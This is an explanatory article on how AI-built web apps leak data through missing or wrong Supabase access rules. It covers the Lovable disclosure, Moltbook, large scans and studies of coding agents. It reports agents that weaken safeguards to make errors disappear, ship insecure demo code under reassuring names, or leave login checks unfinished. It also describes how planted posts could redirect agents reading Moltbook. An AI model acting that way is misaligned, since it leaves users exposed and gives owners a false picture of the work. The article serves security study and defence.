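# Security failures in vibe coding and AI app builders

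## How AI-built applications store data and decide who may see it

Vibe coding is the practice of building software by describing it to an AI model and accepting the resulting code with little or no review. AI app builders such as Lovable, Base44 and Replit turn a description into a running web application and publish it, so a person who cannot read code can put a site online with user accounts and a database. Since 2025, many of these sites have exposed their users' data. Often nobody had to break in, because the database had no rule to stop strangers from reading it. Security engineers call this broken access control, a flaw that lets people read or change data they are not entitled to.

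### A method for weekend projects

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X, which Fowler (2026) reprints in *Vibe Coding*. Karpathy described talking to a coding tool, accepting every change unread and pasting error messages back in without comment, so that one can "forget that the code even exists". He said only that the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

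Fowler distinguishes vibe coding from related practices by whether the programmer reviews the code. Many programmers now have models write all their code but still read it and care about its structure, which Fowler calls agentic programming. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, make the same distinction but use an older term, AI-assisted programming. They define it as work in which developers stay responsible for design, implementation decisions and code review, whereas in vibe coding the AI system takes over much of the authorship and oversight. Fowler regrets that everyday usage blurs the two. The difference matters for security because a reviewer is the person who would ordinarily notice that an access rule is missing. People who cannot read code cannot review it, and the volume of code discourages even those who can. Deng and colleagues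 collected 9,041 open-source vibe-coded projects, and the median project had 8,254 lines across 100 files, with about eight days between the first recorded change and the last.

People who use vibe coding seriously have proposed limits close to Karpathy's. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues built several early products this way, and their paper *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) recommends it for internal tools, interface mockups and proofs of concept. Fowler would limit it to disposable software for its creator or a small group who accept the risks.

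According to *A first look at the build economy* (2026), by the Swedish company Lovable, 80% of the people building on its platform describe their roles as non-technical, and nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry. They make customer databases, HR systems, inventory tools and online shops, and about eight in ten intend to earn money from them. Lovable reported in August 2026 that users had created more than 60 million projects since its launch in November 2024 (*We just raised $400M in Series C funding*, 2026). In *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, Verna (2026), the company's head of growth, reports the latest figures of 1.2 million new projects a week and more than a billion visits a month to applications built with Lovable.

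These are the company's own numbers, and Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, a press report on the June figures, notes that they are unaudited. A project is also not necessarily a published application, and many are presumably abandoned experiments. In Deng and colleagues' collection, 96% of the projects were web applications, but only about 11% had a working public address. That collection came from public code repositories with traces of Lovable or of Claude Code, a coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps), so the 11% is not an estimate for Lovable as a whole. Still, if only 1% of Lovable's projects were live, there would be 600,000 live sites.

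### One request, from the browser to the database

A club secretary might ask an AI app builder for a site where each member signs in and keeps a profile with a name, email address and phone number. In this example, the site stores the profiles in Supabase, a hosted database service that many AI-built applications use. Supabase runs on the open-source database PostgreSQL, or Postgres.

When a member opens the site, the browser downloads the page's text, layout and program code. The code contains the address of the club's Supabase project and a key. The page has no personal data yet. To fill in the profile, the code running on the member's machine sends a request straight to Supabase's Data API, an interface that Supabase generates automatically from the tables in the database. The request specifies the table and rows to fetch, and it includes the key. If the member has signed in, it also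 includes a token from Supabase's sign-in service that identifies them.

Supabase translates these credentials into a role inside the database. A request with only the key runs under the role `anon`, and a request from a signed-in user runs under `authenticated`. Postgres first checks whether the role has a grant, which is permission to use the table at all, and returns an error if it doesn't. If the role has a grant, Postgres applies any row-by-row rules the table has and returns the rows that remain, which the browser displays.

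The request never passed through a server run by the club. In the older and still common design, the browser asks the developer's server for "my profile", code on that server works out who is asking, and only the server talks to the database, using a credential that visitors never see. Visitors therefore cannot write their own database queries. In the browser-to-database design, the query starts on the visitor's machine, and visitors control what their own machines send. The page's code may request only the member's own row, but somebody else can send a different query, and then only a rule in the database protects the other profiles.

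Lovable's applications worked this way when the field's best-known flaw became public in 2025. In *CVE-2025-48757*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, Palmer describes front ends that call the database directly from the browser with a public key and rely only on row-level rules to protect the data.

Putting access rules in the database is a reasonable design because they apply to requests from any program, whereas a programmer who puts the checks in server code has to remember them in every function that touches the data. But if someone forgets a database rule, there is no other check to protect the data.

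### Why the public key is not a leak

Supabase sends this key to every visitor by design, so anyone can find it in the page's code. People who come across one for the first time tend to mistake it for a leaked password. It was long called the "anon key". The current version is the "publishable key", and Supabase is retiring the older format by the end of 2026.

Supabase's *API keys* distinguishes between the public key, which identifies the application making a request, and the sign-in service's token, which identifies the user. Every visitor to the club's site sends the same public key, whether or not they are a member, so having the key doesn't show who someone is and can't entitle them to a particular row.

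The secret key belongs on servers and in background jobs. It maps to a third role, `service_role`, which has an attribute that makes Postgres skip every row-level rule, so anyone who holds the key can read and change the whole database. Supabase's newer secret keys don't work from a browser, which helps catch the common mistake of using them there, but the documentation warns that an attacker can still use a leaked key from other tools.

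A report that an application "exposes its Supabase key" means little unless it specifies which key. The secret key exposes the whole database, while the public key exposes any data that row-level security rules don't protect.

### Four versions of one table

Row-level security (RLS) is the Postgres feature that controls which rows of a table each requester may read or change. The table's owner turns it on and then writes policies, which are rules such as "a user may read only their own row". Supabase's guide, *Row Level Security*, compares a policy to an extra WHERE clause (the part of a query that filters rows) that Postgres adds to every query on the table.

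In this example, the club's `profiles` table has three rows, one each for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and a `user_id` column that records whose row it is. Ana, who has signed in, and a stranger, who has not, each request every row. Both of their roles have a grant to read the table. How many rows each person gets back depends on how the owner or the AI set up the table.

| State of the table | Ana, signed in | Stranger, not signed in |
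|---|---|---|
| RLS off | 3 | 3 |
| RLS on, no policy | 0 | 0 |
| RLS on, policy matches the user to the row | 1 (Ana's own) | 0 |
| RLS on, policy is always true | 3 | 3 |

**With RLS off**, Postgres has no row-level rule to apply, so the grant alone determines access and both people get the whole table. If the grant also covers changes, both can alter or delete rows too. This assumes that both roles have a grant on the table. For years Supabase automatically gave both roles full privileges on each new table. Under a change that Supabase (2026) announced in April, new projects stopped including those grants by default on 30 May, and the company scheduled the same change for existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their grants. Often a table lacks RLS simply because nobody switched it on. According to Supabase's *Securing your API*, tables created in the company's dashboard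 have RLS on from the start, but someone has to enable it for tables created with SQL commands or other tools.

When row-level security (RLS) is on but a table has no policy allowing access, Postgres returns no rows to anyone using the public key. Users cannot see even their own profiles. Because the response is an empty list rather than an error, the page may look as if nobody has filled it in yet.

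A policy can match the user to the row with the condition `auth.uid() = user_id`. The function `auth.uid()` returns the ID of the signed-in user, so when Ana requests every row, she gets only the one whose `user_id` is hers. For the stranger, who isn't signed in, the function returns null, the database's marker for a missing value. A comparison with null is never true, so the stranger gets no rows. A signed-in person who has no profile also gets none. Supabase recommends naming the role in the policy too, so that Postgres does not evaluate the condition at all for signed-out visitors.

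In a **policy that is always true**, the condition is the single word `true`. Ana can read Ben's row and the stranger can read all three rows, just as they could with RLS off. This is appropriate for a table that anyone may read, such as the announcements table in Supabase's own example. On a table of email addresses it is a mistake, and a check that looks only at whether RLS is on and a policy exists will miss it. If the policy applies only to signed-in users, the stranger can't read any rows without an account, but on a site with open registration they can create one and read all three.

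The example covers only reading. Creating, changing and deleting rows need their own policies, and Supabase advises writing one for each operation. A policy for changes can check both the existing row and the proposed new version, so that Ana can edit a phone number but cannot reassign the row to Ben.

Data can be exposed even when a policy is broadly correct. A policy might identify administrators by a label in their account data, but users can edit one of the two fields where Supabase stores such labels. A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, bypasses the underlying table's policies unless its creator sets an option. RLS also controls access to whole rows, so if the club makes its members' rows public to list their names, it exposes their phone numbers too. Palmer advises keeping sensitive and harmless data in separate tables. Postgres can also restrict access to individual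 columns, which Supabase (2026), in a review of its 2025 security work, recommends for data such as salaries and social security numbers.

### What the owner sees

Suppose the secretary tests the site as most people would, by signing up, filling in a profile and looking at the page. Before any profile exists, all four versions return an empty list. Once the table holds only the secretary's row, three of the four return it. Those three still look identical after Ben and Chloe join, provided the page requests only the signed-in user's profile, so the secretary can't tell from the page which version protects the members and which two publish their phone numbers.

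Of the three faulty versions, the one with no policy is the only one that leaks nothing, but it may also be the only one that gets noticed, because the secretary's profile fails to appear. To someone who judges by the screen, the missing profile looks like a bug, and the quickest way to make it appear is to add a policy that is always true, which would expose data. Coding agents can make much the same mistake when success is measured by whether the page works.

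A tester can see the difference by using a second account, or no account, as long as they check what the database returns and not only what the page displays. The automated tests in Supabase's guide repeat each operation as the row's owner, as another signed-in user and as a signed-out visitor, and after each refused change they confirm that the row is intact. Supabase's *Changelog* records an easier tool from April 2026, a preview feature in the dashboard that lets an app's owner run a read query under any role and see which policies apply. Either method helps only app owners who know that access needs testing, and an app builder's customers may not know that policies exist.

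## The Lovable disclosure of 2025 and the open databases found since

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Replit, was looking at the network requests of Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. He changed one request to fetch the whole `users` table, and the database returned every row, including the email addresses of about 500 people.

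Palmer posted the finding on X. According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its replies and took the site down, and later put it back online with a $2 fee. Palmer at first mistook the public key in the page's code for the leak, but the actual fault was that the table had no row-level security.

### A scan of 1,645 projects

The next day Palmer and a Replit colleague, Kody Low, checked whether other Lovable sites had the same flaw as Linkable. Lovable Launched, a showcase of sites built on the platform, had the flaw in its own database, so they got its full list of projects by altering a request. Their script opened each project's homepage, recorded the requests it made to outside services, and resent them after changing them to ask for all the data. It got data from 303 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) in 170 of the 1,645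 projects, or 10.3%.

Palmer published six of these endpoints in anonymized form. Three are tables of users, transactions and subscriptions. The other three are functions that supply access tokens or keys for Google Maps, eBay and Google's AI model Gemini. A policy on a table does not necessarily protect such functions, which may need their own check on who is calling. So the 303 endpoints probably include more than one kind of mistake, although Palmer attributes them all to inadequate row-level security.

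The 10.3% may overstate or understate the share of projects that leaked private data. The script looked only at homepages and never signed in, so it missed any table that loads after login, where Palmer expected to find more sensitive data. But some tables are meant to be public, and Palmer doesn't say how many projects exposed something private. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, a report for the news site Semafor, writes that all 170 exposed information about their users, a stronger claim than Palmer's statement makes. The showcase was also not a random sample of Lovable's projects.

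Both people who found the flaw worked for Replit, a direct competitor of Lovable. The companies' chief executives were soon arguing about it in public. Replit's Amjad Masad criticized Lovable on X, and Lovable's Anton Osika replied that Replit was copying a smaller rival and then bashing it. The rivalry is a good reason to want independent confirmation, and some came within weeks.

### From the first email to the CVE

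Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt three days later but, by Palmer's account, never addressed the substance of the email. On 14 April a software engineer, whom Palmer identifies as an employee of the data company Palantir, posted on X about having "hacked" several sites on Lovable's recommendation page. Albergotti reports that the engineer found home addresses, personal debt amounts, API keys (credentials for paid online services) and some embarrassing prompts in 47 minutes. Palmer and Low sent a formal report to Lovable and Supabase the same day and gave them 45 days before publication.

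Lovable released version 2.0 on 24 April with a security scan that it said would check an app before publication. Palmer says the scan checked only whether a policy existed, not whether it was correct. Albergotti gives a similar description but relies on Palmer's report, so it is not independent confirmation. If Palmer is right, the scan would have caught Linkable's original fault but not a policy that is always true. Palmer also writes in the technical notice that Lovable's publishing step warns about tables that have no protection at all.

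Lovable sounded more confident in a public thread on X that month, telling users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti thought this mixed message was a worse mistake than the vulnerability.

Palmer went back to Linkable on 24 May. The site now charged for its service, and a Lovable employee was maintaining it. The data had moved to a different table, and row-level security seemed to work for signed-in users. But when Palmer removed the header that carries the user's sign-in token, the database treated the request as coming from someone who wasn't signed in and applied no restrictions. Palmer could read and write to the table. As a test, Palmer inserted a record with the payment status "paid" without going through Stripe, which processed the site's payments.

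That test shows that the problem was more serious than leaked email addresses, because the site used a database field to determine who had paid, and any visitor could fill in that field. It also shows that a partial fix can look complete. Anyone who tested the new version with two ordinary accounts would have concluded that it was safe, because only people without an account could exploit the remaining flaw.

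Palmer and Low published their finding on 29 May, and it appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities the next day. The entry covers Lovable up to 15 April 2025 and gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Palmer and Low had rated the flaw in their April report as a threat only to confidentiality, but the published score adds a low impact on integrity, meaning that an attacker can also change data. The entry carries a "disputed" tag because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

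A CVE entry usually points to a version of some software, and users fix the problem by installing a newer one. CVE-2025-48757 had no such update because the weakness was in the separate databases of Lovable's customers. Palmer's notice lists no fixed version, and each owner had to find and repair their own tables. The 9.3 severity score rates what an attacker could do to a project with the flaw, not how common the flaw was.

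### Moltbook

The next well-known case, unrelated to Lovable, was Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook", and credited AI with building it from a vision of the architecture.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, looked at Moltbook on 31 January. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how they found the Supabase address and public key in the page's code, then used them to request a few rows of the `agents` table, which contained the agents' secret tokens. When they requested tables that did not exist, the error messages suggested the names of ones that did. Using this and a second query interface, they mapped the whole database, about 4.75 million records.

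The tokens belonged to 1.5 million registered agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. The database also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some of these conversations, agents had shared working keys for OpenAI's services, so the leak also exposed OpenAI accounts, although OpenAI had no part in Moltbook. Fortune (2026) also reported that anyone on the internet could write to the platform's core systems as well as read from them. This is particularly dangerous on a site read by AI agents, because an attacker could edit a popular post to include instructions that the agents might follow.

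Moltbook had the simplest fault, a database with no row-level rules, but fixing it took four rounds over just under three hours. The first two closed the tables Wiz had reported. Wiz's researchers then found that they could still edit posts, and edited one to prove it. After the team blocked that, the researchers found more open tables, including a list of 29,631 people who had signed up for an upcoming product. The fourth fix covered everything. The team needed four rounds even with professional researchers helping, so an app's owner working alone could easily stop after the first.

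Although Wiz sells security products and has an interest in publicizing security failures, it tested its claims on the live system, and a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same misconfiguration.

### A login check in reverse

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an AI-powered education application that Lovable hosted. Lovable had featured it on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* gives Khan's description of the worst one: "if you're a logged-in user, deny access." The check existed and it ran, but somebody or something had written the condition backwards, so it turned away signed-in users and let strangers through. (Despite the headline, the article describes security holes and no malware.)

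A stranger who never signed in could read every user's data and delete their accounts. Strangers could also alter credit balances, email users in bulk, open the courses and grade submitted work. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* puts the exposure at 18,697 user records, of which 4,538 were student accounts from institutions including UC Berkeley and UC Davis. Khan reported the problem to Lovable's support desk, which closed the ticket without responding. A Lovable spokesperson later said that every project comes with a free security scan before publication and that developers decide whether to act on its recommendations.

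A scan that only checks whether access control exists would be unlikely to catch this. A program can easily detect a missing rule, but to detect an inverted one it needs a definition of who should have access, or it has to try the request as different people and compare the responses. Linkable had a similar outward symptom in May 2025, when signing out gave a visitor more access.

The Next Web also says that about 70% of Lovable applications had row-level security disabled entirely, but it gives no source for the figure. Palmer and Low's scan does not support it, because the scan checked which homepage requests returned data and did not inspect each database's settings.

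### Two large scans in 2026

The security company UpGuard published *Everything Everywhere*, a study of sites that use Supabase, on 23 September 2026. Its researchers collected about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using the service. According to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a sales page from another security vendor, Abbi Labs, the researchers found the domains through BuiltWith, which catalogues the technology behind websites, and Google's Chrome UX Report, which covers sites that Chrome users visit.

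According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, the researchers took each site's public key from its code and used it to request a table called `users`, the most obvious name for a table of people. If no such table existed, the database sometimes returned the name of another table that they could read, much as Moltbook's had. They found 16,326 databases with readable tables this way.

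Abbi Labs reports that 9,104 of the databases, or 56%, had personal data. UpGuard's researchers inferred the contents of most of these databases from table and column names, so a column called `email` could count even if it held only test entries. A smaller share appeared to hold passwords or login tokens, and a few had columns that looked like bank card details.

UpGuard examined several databases to confirm that the problem affected real people. One belonged to a service for creators of adult content and held 65,467 user records, with names, dates of birth, identity document details and payment information. It also held more than 100,000 private messages. A parking service had exposed the phone numbers, number plates and visit histories of over 100,000 customers, along with staff notes. A company that helps people move to Canada had stored 884 passwords in plain text. Another database,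 connected to an African country's consular service, exposed the personal details and addresses of 25,000 people, including where some were staying temporarily. Antipov reports that UpGuard notified the owners when it confirmed a substantial exposure.

Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, examined only Lovable. It worked with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, which had received a first tip in August and ran the story on 3 November. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes the method. The firm searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from December 2025 to September 2026 and found 159,041 Lovable projects, of which 34,545 stored their data in Supabase. Of those, 24,664 sent database records to visitors on the first page load, without a login. In 7,403 projects, the records included email addresses.

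The researchers used the same key to send further read-only requests. The data they retrieved included more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages from a forum, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers. They did not copy whole databases, so the open collections may be larger than these figures. Crissy Field has not published which access-control mistakes it found, to avoid giving attackers instructions. Lovable told Handelsblatt that the problem affects the whole industry.

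The figure of 24,664 is not a count of leaks, because a shop built with Lovable has to load its products before anyone signs in, and a blog has to load its posts. Email addresses are a better sign of a leak, but Crissy Field warns that the 7,403 are not confirmed leaks either, because some are public contact addresses or test data. It also says that Common Crawl does not give a representative sample of Lovable's applications. Like UpGuard, the firm sells security services.

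### Why the percentages do not form a trend

| Scan | Starting set | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 projects in Lovable's showcase | An altered homepage request returns all the data | 170 (10.3%) |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites with signs of Supabase | A stranger can read a table, usually `users` | 16,326 databases (about 5%) |
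| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | The first page load includes database records | 24,664 (71%) |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | The same 34,545 projects | Those records include email addresses | 7,403 (21%) |

This table does not show that Lovable's rate rose from 10% to 71% in twenty months, or that its projects are four times as likely to leak data as Supabase sites in general.

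The choice of denominator can change a rate a lot. Crissy Field's 7,403 projects with email addresses are 30% of the projects that returned records, 21% of those that use Supabase and under 5% of all the Lovable projects it found. Palmer and Low divided by every project in the showcase, including any without a database. UpGuard compared a number of databases with a number of domains, and two domains can share one database, so its figure isn't quite a rate.

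The tests differ just as much. UpGuard mostly tried one table name, so it would have missed a site with a locked `users` table and an open table of messages. Crissy Field started from whatever a page loaded, which picks up a lot of harmless public content. Palmer and Low also started from the homepage, but rewrote each request to fetch everything.

UpGuard's sites are also not all AI-built. Professional programmers used Supabase before the term "vibe coding" existed, and they forget access rules too. *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames applications designed by AI coding agents. That may be right for many of the sites, but the method, as Antipov describes it, does not establish who or what wrote each one, so the 16,326 figure cannot show that AI-written applications leak more often than others.

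Cornelißen concludes from the Crissy Field numbers that little has changed overall since May 2026, when Christopher Helm examined 670 German websites and found nearly half of the Supabase databases open. The two studies can't settle that, because showing a trend would require running the same test on comparable samples at two dates. The scans do show, at least, that well after the 2025 disclosure researchers could still open databases of passports, private messages and passwords with a key that any visitor receives.

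### What is known about misuse

Most of the documented access was by people who were looking for flaws and reported them. In the formal report of April 2025, Palmer and Low answered "yes" to the question of whether anyone was actively exploiting the vulnerability, but their evidence was the engineer's post on X. That engineer took real people's data from live sites, which proves that the attack worked but is very different from a criminal selling the data. The Next Web writes that Moltbook was "breached", and its figures for the exposure are the same ones Wiz's researchers published.

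Cornelißen reports that, according to Handelsblatt, data thieves could have been exploiting the holes in Lovable applications for at least a year. Albergotti found vibe coders on X and Reddit describing attacks on their new apps, including one who wrote in March 2025, "Guys, I'm under attack", but nothing links those posts to open database tables. None of these accounts identifies a thief who used this flaw or a victim who lost money through it.

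That absence is weak evidence of safety. A thief who copies an open table sends the same kind of request as the site's own page, so the owner would have to study the database's logs to notice. Owners are more likely to notice a stolen API key, because a thief who uses it runs up charges on their account. People whose passport numbers are copied may never learn where the thief got them.

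## Why coding agents produce insecure applications, and what reduces it

The people who scanned live sites could see that a database was open, but not how that had happened. Deng and colleagues had the source code and full change history of the applications they studied, so they could look for the change that introduced each flaw.

### An audit of 200 live applications

The researchers collected 9,041 projects in which an AI agent made the first recorded change and AI accounted for at least 90% of all changes and 90% of the lines. Of these projects, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random.

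The researchers first audited every application with two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, giving each two different sets of security instructions. This produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. After merging duplicates and dropping flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether an attacker could exploit each one, trying a harmless attack on the live site where it could, which left 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers reviewed these separately and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. More than 40% of the merged candidates failed these checks, so a vendor that publishes the raw output of an AI audit may overstate the number of exploitable flaws.

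Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, with a median of six flaws among those 182. Of all the flaws, 65.8% were rated critical or high. Broken access control was the most common and affected 64% of the applications. It includes missing database policies and server functions that never check who is calling. Just over half of the applications had injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as program code or as part of a database query. About as many had faulty login or session checks.

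The auditors probably didn't miss much. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the auditors' results and found nothing new, though 20 is a small sample.

### Where the flaws came from

Two of the researchers also read the code, comments and change history behind each flaw, described how it arose, and sorted their descriptions into eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happens | Flaws |
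|---|---|---|
| Unstated security rule | The agent leaves out a protection that the user did not ask for | 658 |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent builds an insecure stand-in so that there is something to show | 174 |
| Protection not carried over | The agent protects some functions and leaves similar ones open | 110 |
| Fix that removes a safeguard | The agent clears an error by weakening a check | 100 |
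| Step left to the user | The agent relies on a precaution that the user does not take | 72 |
| Forgotten task | The agent marks security work as unfinished and never returns to it | 50 |
| Invented fact | The agent relies on a function or property that does not exist | 13 |
| Insecure instruction | The user asks for something unsafe and gets it | 9 |

**Unstated rules** account for more than half of the flaws. A club secretary who asks for member profiles is unlikely to add that strangers must not read them, or that the server should scramble passwords before storing them. The site looks the same with or without these protections. In one of the audited applications, the agent wrote an outside service's response straight into the page without neutralizing any code in it, so an attacker could run a script in a visitor's browser.

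How much an omission matters depends partly on the application's framework. Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build the same web application from prompts that left security unspecified, then ran 33 attacks on the results. Applications built on FastAPI passed 92–96% of these tests, and those built on Next.js passed 73–75%. About half of the gap came from checks that FastAPI supplies automatically.

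In a **demo-oriented design**, the insecure part is intentional. One application stored users' access tokens for another service in the browser, after passing them through a function called `encrypt`. The function only applied Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and a comment explained that this was for a demo. The function's name would probably have reassured a user who skimmed the code. Of the flaws in this group, 79% were rated critical or high.

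Agents also **fail to extend new protections** to older code. In one project, the agent wrote an API key check and applied it to a new group of functions but left 11 existing functions unprotected. Conversely, an agent can add a new function that bypasses a check the rest of the application enforces.

In the 100 **fixes that removed a safeguard**, the user complained that something was broken and the agent made the error go away. One agent responded to a Supabase sign-in error by adding a second login route with a fixed username and password written into the code.

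### A login that never checks the password

One of Deng and colleagues' examples is a login route, the piece of server code that handles sign-in. It works like this:

1. The browser sends the email address and password that the visitor typed.
2. The code looks up the user with that email address.
3. A comment says that password verification should go here once the users table has a password field, and adds, "For now, just log them in."
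4. The code signs the visitor in as that user.

The code receives the password but never compares it with anything. Anyone who knows a user's email address can type any password and get into the account.

An owner who tests this with the correct password, as people tend to do, will see it work. They would have to enter a wrong password on purpose to discover the problem. The paper classes this as a forgotten task. There were only 50 such flaws, but 90% of them were critical or high severity, because the unfinished part was often the login or permission check.

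The researchers could see a user's instructions only if these had survived in the project's files or comments, as in the project whose instructions told the agent to "protect" a secret key with a Caesar cipher. They acknowledge that their count of nine insecure instructions is therefore too low. Some of the flaws they sorted into other groups may also have come from insecure instructions.

### Replaying 70 old mistakes

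To find out what would have prevented these flaws, the researchers chose 70 of them, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent to build the same feature again, without mentioning the security rule at stake. They then checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had come back.

The baseline used a short, non-expert prompt and GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. Some changed the prompt, some changed the model, and one changed the agent harness, which is the software, instructions and checks around the model. Each configuration had 210 runs, three per flaw.

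| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness includes security-hardening instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
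| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code worked as well as purpose-made security instructions. With the production-ready prompt, flaws from unstated rules recurred in 6% of runs, down from 24%. Fixes that remove a safeguard recurred in almost half of the baseline runs and still recurred in about a quarter of the runs with either approach.

The result for the detailed prompt is surprising because an experienced developer might write a similar prompt. The paper's explanation, based on the agents' logs, is that an agent with detailed instructions follows them more literally and uses less of its own judgment about security. The prompt had technical detail but not the security rule in question, so the experiment does not show that expert security instructions do harm.

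A better model helped only up to a point. Terra repeated far fewer mistakes than Luna, but Sol did no better than Terra.

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of those, the agent had recognized the risk but often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing it. Such notes are little use to someone who can't read code. Deng and colleagues recommend that the harness stop an agent from finishing while a known risk remains. Chance also plays a part, since three identical runs gave differing results in 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration.

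The 11.0% measures how often the agent introduced one chosen flaw when asked for production-ready code, not the share of applications that would be insecure if everyone asked for it. Each run tested for only that flaw, whereas the flawed applications in the audit had a median of six. If an application offers six opportunities for a serious mistake, and the agent makes each one 11% of the time, independently of the rest, about half of such applications would have at least one flaw. The real figure could be higher or lower, because mistakes by the same agent are unlikely to be independent, and the 70 flaws tested were all ones that an agent had already made once.

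### Security instructions for a whole application

The replay tested single features, while *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) tested whole applications. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built six applications twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description plus a general list of security requirements. The plain versions had 51 confirmed flaws, including all 13 rated critical or high, and the versions with security requirements had 24. One plain version had the secret for signing login tokens written in its code, so an attacker who obtained the secret could impersonate any user. Andročec confirmed this flaw by manual testing, and no automated scanner had identified it as exploitable.

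The study was only a pilot, with six pairs, one run of each and a single person judging the results. The much larger follow-up, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), covers 400 applications. Claude Code and Codex each built applications from 100 specifications, once with a fixed paragraph of security requirements and once without. The paragraph reduced scanner findings by about a third with both tools. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

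However, high-severity findings overall rose from 301 to 398, so the pilot's most encouraging result did not hold. The increase came from dependencies, the third-party packages an application installs. Applications built with the security paragraph declared about twice as many dependencies, and known high-severity vulnerabilities in those packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of these packages had no purpose. Among JavaScript applications whose specification mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 built with the paragraph declared a sign-in or session package, compared with 17 of 38 built without it.

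However, the number of known vulnerabilities per package did not increase. All of the new vulnerabilities in the JavaScript applications came from three packages. Twelve applications used alternatives to these packages, and none of the twelve had a high-severity vulnerability in its dependencies. Andročec suggests naming suitable packages in the prompt, although the experiment did not test that directly.

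A bigger limitation is that the follow-up relied on automated scanners and did not confirm that the findings were exploitable. Most of the improvement was in problems that scanners detect easily, such as missing security headers and insecure cookie settings. A scanner has no information about which members should be allowed to see which profiles, so the study provides little evidence about broken access control, the most common problem in the audit of live applications.

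### Harder tasks and newer models

Security reminders helped much less in SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 programming tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the tasks from features of open-source Python projects that human programmers had first written insecurely and later fixed. They removed each feature, had an agent write it again, and tested whether the new code worked and whether it had the old flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet, using the SWE-agent harness, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, more than any other combination of model and harness. Its code both worked and was secure for only 11.8%.

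When the researchers told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the secure share rose to 15.1% and the working share fell slightly. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the secure share was 14.5%, but only half of its solutions worked.

Andročec attributes the difference from the 400-application study to timing. In a new application, the agent gets the instruction while it is choosing its defaults, but in an existing project those defaults are already set. Timing can't be the whole explanation, since the replay experiment also used existing projects and a request for production-ready code helped there. It probably also matters that the SusVibes baseline already included a general security reminder, which left the hints less to add, and that some SusVibes flaws are much subtler than a login that ignores the password. For example, one agent's password check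 returned too quickly in certain cases, so an attacker could work out which usernames existed by timing the replies.

Newer models do considerably better. Endor Labs, a security company with a product for coding agents, keeps a leaderboard called the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which is based on an extended version of the benchmark. By the end of May 2026, the best secure score on it was 24%. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 37.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, compared with 19.6% for Fable 5.0. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 34.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

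These scores exclude solutions that an agent had evidently copied or remembered from the published fix. Excluding them lowered some models' scores substantially, with Claude Opus 5 falling from 46.4% to 32.4%. Each agent attempted each task once and was told to follow good security practice.

This progress is consistent with the replay experiment, which compared three models of one generation. Part of the rise comes from models completing more tasks, because code has to work before it can count as secure. The share of working solutions that passed the security tests rose from about 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 42% for GPT-6 Astra, and it was 43% for Fable 5.1, so more than half of the best models' working solutions still failed.

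The harness can matter almost as much as a new model. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 scored 29% in the Cursor harness and 19% in Claude Code.

### Would people have done better?

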